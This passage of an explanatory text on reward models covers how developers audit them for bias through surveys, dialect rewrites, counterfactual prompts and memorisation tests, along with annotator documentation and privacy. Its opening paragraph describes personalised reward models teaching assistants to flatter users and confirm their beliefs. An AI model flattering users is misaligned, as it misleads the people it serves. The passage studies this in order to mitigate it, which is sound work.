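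Personal reward models could also flatter people more effectively. Suppose a user chooses the answer that agrees with her 90% of the time, while other people's choices on the same prompts split evenly. A pooled model gives agreement almost no reward advantage, but a personal one gives it an advantage of ln(90/10), or 2.20. The personal model would do well on accuracy tests because it predicts her choices correctly. Over time, two users with opposite beliefs could each get an assistant that confirms what they already think. None of the experiments above measured this. A developer could reduce the risk by personalising length, format and technical level, where tastes differ harmlessly, and using shared scores for accuracy and for whether to challenge the user. Asking people what kind of assistant they want, as well as which answer they like, would help the novelist who enjoys flattery but wishes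 she didn't.

Some limits have to apply to everyone. Dong and colleagues found that personalisation could reduce a reward model's performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, even when nobody intended to make it less safe. One remedy is to reject any answer that falls below a common standard before using personal scores to rank the rest. In the example about the parents, an assistant might advise one user to tell them soon and another to wait, but it would always consider first whether she could lose her home. The developer still has to decide who sets that standard, and users who disagree with it can't change it through their personal models.

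## Auditing a reward model and documenting its data

Developers usually test a reward model by setting aside some comparisons before training and counting how often the model scores the chosen answer higher. This held-out accuracy measures how well the model predicts the judgments of the people who supplied the data. It can't show whose views the model reflects, because the test comparisons come from the same annotators, following the same guidelines and using the same interface. If the annotators shared a prejudice, a reward model that learned it would do better on the test.

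Accuracy also changes little when a reward model ranks responses to contested questions differently. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on a tenth of the test comparisons, and two reward models each get 95% of the rest right. One always ranks the majority's choice higher on the contested comparisons and scores 91.5% overall. The other always ranks the minority's choice higher and scores 89.5%. The two models give opposite rankings on every contested comparison, but their leaderboard scores would differ by only two points.

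*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in values among ten leading models on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. An auditor therefore has to directly examine the scores a model gives to texts. She can compare them with people's survey answers, change one feature of a text and see whether its score changes, or retrain the model with one part of the training setup changed.

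### Comparing scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with people who had answered opinion surveys. The main source was 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every option as a reply to the question, then converted the scores into shares:

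share of option c = e^(r_c) / (sum of e^r over all the options)

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The alignment between a reward model and a group is then the average, over all questions, of

1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, counting one step each time a share moves to the next option. An alignment of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

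For example, a survey might ask whether a change would be good or bad for the country.

| | Very good | Somewhat good | Somewhat bad | Very bad | Alignment with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's answers | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | – |
| Model with the opposite view | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Model that scores all options equally | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |

A figure of 0.67 sounds like fair agreement, although the model leans the opposite way from the group. The model with no opinion does better still. Absolute alignment is therefore hard to interpret, and in Elle's results it depended mainly on the choice of reward model. Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. (PRISM's answers have no natural order, so Elle used a different distance there.)

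The ranking of the groups was more consistent across models. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.30 among ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They were also relatively close to people earning under $30,000, but far from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

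Elle argues that if the models had independent preferences, every group would get a similar average rank, so the consistent order is evidence of a shared social bias. But several reward models with fairly flat scores could also rank the groups in the same order without sharing any opinion, because a model that scores all options equally aligns best with whichever group spreads its answers most evenly. Such a model's alignment would be 0.97 with a group that answered 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, but 0.64 with one that answered 2%, 8%, 20% and 70%. People with strong political views probably choose the end options more often, which would put them near the bottom. An auditor can check for this by measuring how far the real models' rankings differ from that of a dummy model that scores every option equally.

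Reading opinions from multiple-choice options has other weaknesses. Reward models learn to score replies to users, and "somewhat bad" is an unusual reply, so its score may depend more on the wording than on the opinion. Elle varied the question's format and found that the ranking of the options held up, but tested this on only one survey question. The result also differs from that of Occhipinti and colleagues, who found that language models' ratings of offensiveness and politeness were closest to those of college-educated people. Both results could be right, since the models and tasks were different, but then a model doesn't "represent" any single group.

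Elle also tried three ways of describing a particular group in the prompt to bring the models closer to it. The effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the description. A developer therefore probably can't fix a poor match with an instruction.

### Rewriting the same text in another dialect

An auditor can test a reward model without surveys by using two versions of a text that differ in one respect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rejected Dialects* with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada.

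Researchers took comparisons from RewardBench, removed those about programming, and used software with fixed rules to rewrite the prompt and both answers in each of the remaining 1,843. For example, the software changed "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The rules are meant to preserve meaning, so the better answer should stay the same.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten comparisons. The drop averaged four percentage points, ranged from one to seven, and was statistically significant for 12 models. On the PIN question, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied "1234" in the original version, but lower in the rewritten one.

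The models also scored the rewritten answers 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations lower than the originals. They did this even when the prompt was in African American Language, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to reply in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

It is less clear that the models were reacting to the dialect. When speakers of African American Language judged earlier output from the pronunciation rules, they gave it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for sounding natural. The reward models may have scored the text lower because it sounded unnatural. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts are a poor substitute for chatbot answers because they were mostly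 social media posts and the models scored them without a prompt.

The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of a fault, because both answers in a rewritten comparison are equally clumsy and a general penalty for clumsiness would mostly cancel out. An auditor could test the other result with a control, such as mainstream English that software has made equally awkward.

Whether a chatbot should reply in African American Language is a separate question. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the language found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours replies in standard English may therefore match what many of these users want, but they would not want one that is worse at recognising good answers to their questions.

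### Changing only the person in the prompt

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) reported a stricter version of the matched-text test. They kept the answer identical and changed only whether the prompt described a Black or a White person, or a woman or a man. They used prompts where this should make no difference, such as a request for cooking instructions. A language model answered both versions of each prompt, and one widely used reward model, from Skywork, scored each answer under both versions.

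| Change in the score of the same answer | All answers | Answers written for the White or male version | Answers written for the Black or female version |
|---|---|---|---|
| White prompt minus Black prompt | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Male prompt minus female prompt | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The apparent favouritism in the first column would not by itself affect training. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add 0.24 to every score under the White prompts without changing the loss. The reinforcement learning method that Demir and colleagues used also compares answers only within a prompt. Scores under different prompts therefore have no common scale, and an auditor who reports a difference between them as a bias may be reporting an arbitrary constant.

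The difference between the other two columns does matter. An answer written for a man gains 0.379 when the prompt describes a man, while an answer written for a woman gains only 0.088. The gap between the two answers shifts by 0.29 when the person changes. If the two answers otherwise scored the same, the model would give the answer written for a man a 54% chance of being preferred when the prompt describes a man and 46% when it describes a woman. The answers in this test contained no words for race or gender that would have needed changing, so the reward model was responding to subtler differences in content or tone.

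This effect is small in any one comparison, but training a language model against the score can amplify it. When Demir and colleagues trained a small language model this way, its answers became more helpful, but it also treated otherwise identical people more differently in yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They reduced the problem, but couldn't eliminate it, by adding a training term that compared the answers for both people under the same prompt. They tested only one reward model, so others might show larger or smaller effects.

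In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used image reward models to repeatedly adjust generated images so that they scored higher. After adjustment with two of the models, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White. When the team scored matched pictures of people at work, the scores also tracked the real share of women in each occupation. Image reward models learn from different data than text reward models, so these results are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

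### Training different base models on the same comparisons

None of these tests can show where a bias came from. Christian and colleagues examined one possible source, the base model, by comparing how reward models score single words. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. They compared scores for words from lists that psychologists had compiled, some about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and others about relationships, such as "love" and "friendship". Among the ten leading reward models, those built from Meta's Llama ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than those built from Google's Gemma did. These differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

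Different developers had trained many of these models on different data, so the team ran a controlled experiment, training reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on the same comparisons and with the same settings. The gap in values was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. It also appeared in the probabilities the base models assigned to the words before any preference training.

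The amount of data mattered more than its source. The team used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, and it took about 100,000 to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma. The PRISM conversations yield only about 58,000. A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen models favoured relationship words even more strongly than Gemma, and it still differed from the other two after training on 106,000 comparisons.

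These results suggest that a reward model can have preferences that are not in the data collected to train it, contrary to a common presumption. The differences may persist because thousands of choices between emails or explanations of code contain little information about freedom and love, just as a choice between two secular answers can't show how much annotators value faith. The base model's existing tendency would then survive training.

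The experiment is limited by its one-word answers, which are unlike normal chatbot replies, though the team cites earlier work that found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. The trained models also had only two or three billion parameters. The difference between the Llama and Gemma base models grew with size, even though one might expect larger models to have weaker biases of this kind.

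### Shortcuts in the dataset

A reward model can also learn accidents of how somebody assembled the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset. Each comparison was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. The researchers then calculated

memorisation = average probability of the recorded choice when the comparison was in the training data − average probability when it was left out

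If the model gives the annotator's choice a 90% chance after training on that comparison and a 40% chance without it, the memorisation is 0.5. The model can reproduce the choice but hasn't learned anything from the other comparisons that would have predicted it.

The answers in the PRISM data came from 21 language models, and which model wrote an answer was one of the best predictors of memorisation. The reward models apparently recognised the style of models that people usually liked and scored their answers higher, so they had to memorise the cases where somebody preferred an answer from a less popular model. They also tended to score long answers and those that complied with the request higher, and had to memorise cases where annotators chose a short answer or a refusal.

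In the Community Alignment data, the reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these people came from a second wave of recruitment, which the organisers had added to include more of them. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between them and the other annotators in English proficiency or in the subjects they discussed. But the wave may have differed in other ways that affected the choices, so it is hard for an auditor to tell whether the gap reflects what less educated people want from a chatbot or how these annotators were recruited.

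These associations don't establish what caused the models to behave this way. The estimates for individual comparisons are also noisy because each comparison was left out only five times. But the study gives another reason to distrust held-out accuracy. If a random split puts the same answer-writing models and recruitment waves in both the training and the test data, shortcuts that will fail elsewhere raise a reward model's test accuracy. A developer can get a more realistic estimate by holding out an entire wave, an entire group of annotators or every answer from one model.

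### Separating the causes

A bias in a reward model can have causes other than biased annotators. Suppose an auditor finds that a reward model scores mainstream English above African American Language. The annotators may have marked the dialect down, or the guidelines may have told them to reward "correct" grammar. They may never have seen an answer in the dialect, in which case the score comes from the base model and from whatever the dialect resembles in the data. The audit texts may also have been poorly written. Recruiting different annotators would help in the first case but might not help in the others.

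The developer can separate the annotators' influence from the base model's by varying both in the same experiment:

1. Two pools of annotators independently judge the same pairs of answers, under the same guidelines and in the same interface.
2. The developer trains reward models on each pool's choices, using at least two base models and otherwise identical settings.
3. It repeats each training run several times, with a fresh random draw of annotators from the pool and a new random seed, to see how much the results vary by chance.
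4. It gives every reward model the same audit, and asks both pools to judge the audit texts themselves.

Suppose the audit measures how much higher the models score the mainstream version of an answer, and that the average gaps are as follows.

| Base model | Choices from pool X | Choices from pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Changing the pool changes the gap by 0.4 with either base model, and changing the base model changes it by 0.3 with either pool. An auditor who had seen only the Llama model trained on pool X might have attributed the whole 0.9 gap to the annotators. The smallest gap, 0.2, could come from something all four reward models share, such as the guidelines, the candidate answers or a tendency common to both base models. The developer can test the effect of the guidelines by changing them while keeping the pool fixed.

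In real results, the two causes may interact. If changing the pool made a difference of 0.4 with Llama and none with Gemma, the effect of each cause would depend on the other, and the developer would have to report each combination separately.

Asking annotators to judge the audit texts is a cheap, direct check. If pool X splits evenly between the two versions of an answer, but a reward model trained on its choices scores the mainstream version 0.9 higher, the difference didn't come from a preference the annotators would express when asked. The model might still have generalised from their other choices, such as a habit of rejecting answers with spelling mistakes.

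The smallest dataset that Christian and colleagues used had 13,000 comparisons. Collecting that many from each of two pools would cost at least $26,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison. With so little data, the base model will probably have more influence than it would in a commercial reward model. The developer should therefore also train on half the data to see how quickly that influence fades as data is added.

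### The record an auditor needs

Outsiders can seldom run this experiment, because they don't know how the developer collected the data. The table lists what they would need.

| Part of the record | What the developer should write down | What an auditor can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Where, when and how it recruited people, its entry tests, and how many comparisons each person made | Whether one group, wave or very busy annotator explains a result |
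| Pay and conditions | Rates, time limits, quality checks and reasons for rejecting work | Whether people had reason to hurry or conform |
| Guidelines | Every version with its dates, and the answers given to annotators' questions | Whether a bias follows from a rule |
| Interface | Layout, order, response options and the source of the candidate answers | Whether annotators could express the preference in question |
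| Disagreements | Each person's choice on shared pairs, including ties and skipped items | Whether a small score gap hides a split |
| Combination rule | Weights, filters, and whether training used every choice or only the majority's | Whether the choices or their treatment decided the outcome |
| Model | The base model, training settings and audit results | Whether the bias was there before the comparisons |

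Two existing formats cover much of this. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz and colleagues, 2022) is a set of questions for people who build datasets with paid annotators. The questions cover how they defined the task, chose the annotators and the platform, handled disagreement, and plan to release and maintain the data. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) covers what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, whom it affects, and how they will monitor it. The report is meant to be updated as the system changes, which suits reward models because developers keep collecting comparisons and revising guidelines.

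A developer could document the data with *CrowdWorkSheets* and the model with a reward report, but the two must be linked. For example, if version 3 of the guidelines introduced a bias, an auditor can find it only if each comparison is labeled with its guideline version and the reward report lists the comparisons used to train each model.

### What developers disclose

Public disclosure about preference data varies widely. OpenAI described how it made InstructGPT's data in enough detail for outsiders to criticise it, while the Gemini 3 Pro model card mentions that people's preferences played a part without identifying whose. Mire and colleagues note that outsiders have little information about who annotated most preference datasets. The fullest records come from research datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment, and Verhoeven and colleagues used these records to trace an odd result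 to a recruitment wave.

Companies may have good reason to withhold some safety examples and the comparisons they paid for, but not basic facts such as the number of annotators, their countries, their pay range or how often they agreed with each other.

The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documents describing where their training data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and what the model is designed to optimise. Regulators can request these documents, while the public gets a summary of the training content. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the technical documents must also cover labelling procedures where relevant. The Act doesn't expressly require companies to document annotators' pay, how often annotators agreed, or the rule for combining their choices. A company could therefore describe its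 data in general terms and still leave out most of what an auditor would need to explain a reward model's scores.

### Releasing individual annotators' choices

An auditor needs each annotator's choices, not just summary figures, to find out whether a few people dominate the data, whether disagreement is stable or random, and whether a different voting rule would have changed the result. But these records can reveal who the annotators are. Someone who judged answers about abortion, religion or her own government could then face trouble from her family, her employer or the state.

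Removing names isn't enough to prevent this. PRISM's profiles include age, gender, religion, marital status and region. With the categories in Elle's study (six age bands, three genders, five religious categories, four marital statuses and ten regions), there are 3,600 possible combinations for only 1,500 participants, so many people are likely to be the only one with their combination. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model could use such unique profiles to recognise individual annotators, and a curious colleague could do the same. The prompts annotators write can also identify them.

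PRISM's participants agreed to take part in research, and the dataset replaces their names with codes. A contractor who needs the work is less free to refuse, so her signature on a consent form is weaker evidence that she agreed willingly.

Developers can reduce the risk of exposing annotators by separating facts about the process from facts about the person. The recruitment wave, guideline version, screen layout and date of a comparison usually apply to hundreds of people, so publishing them reveals little about any one annotator. Random ID numbers let outsiders study how consistent annotators are and how much of the data comes from a few people, without knowing anyone's age or religion. Somebody who already knows a few of an annotator's choices might still identify her, so developers can drop the IDs on sensitive subjects and publish only totals.

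Data on annotators' personal traits needs tighter control. The developer can give vetted researchers access under a contract, or let an outside auditor analyze the data on the developer's own computers and take away only results for groups above a minimum size. This protects annotators better than publication does, but small communities may disappear from the results. The developer can also still choose an auditor it expects to be friendly. Letting someone else choose the auditor would address that problem without exposing the annotators.
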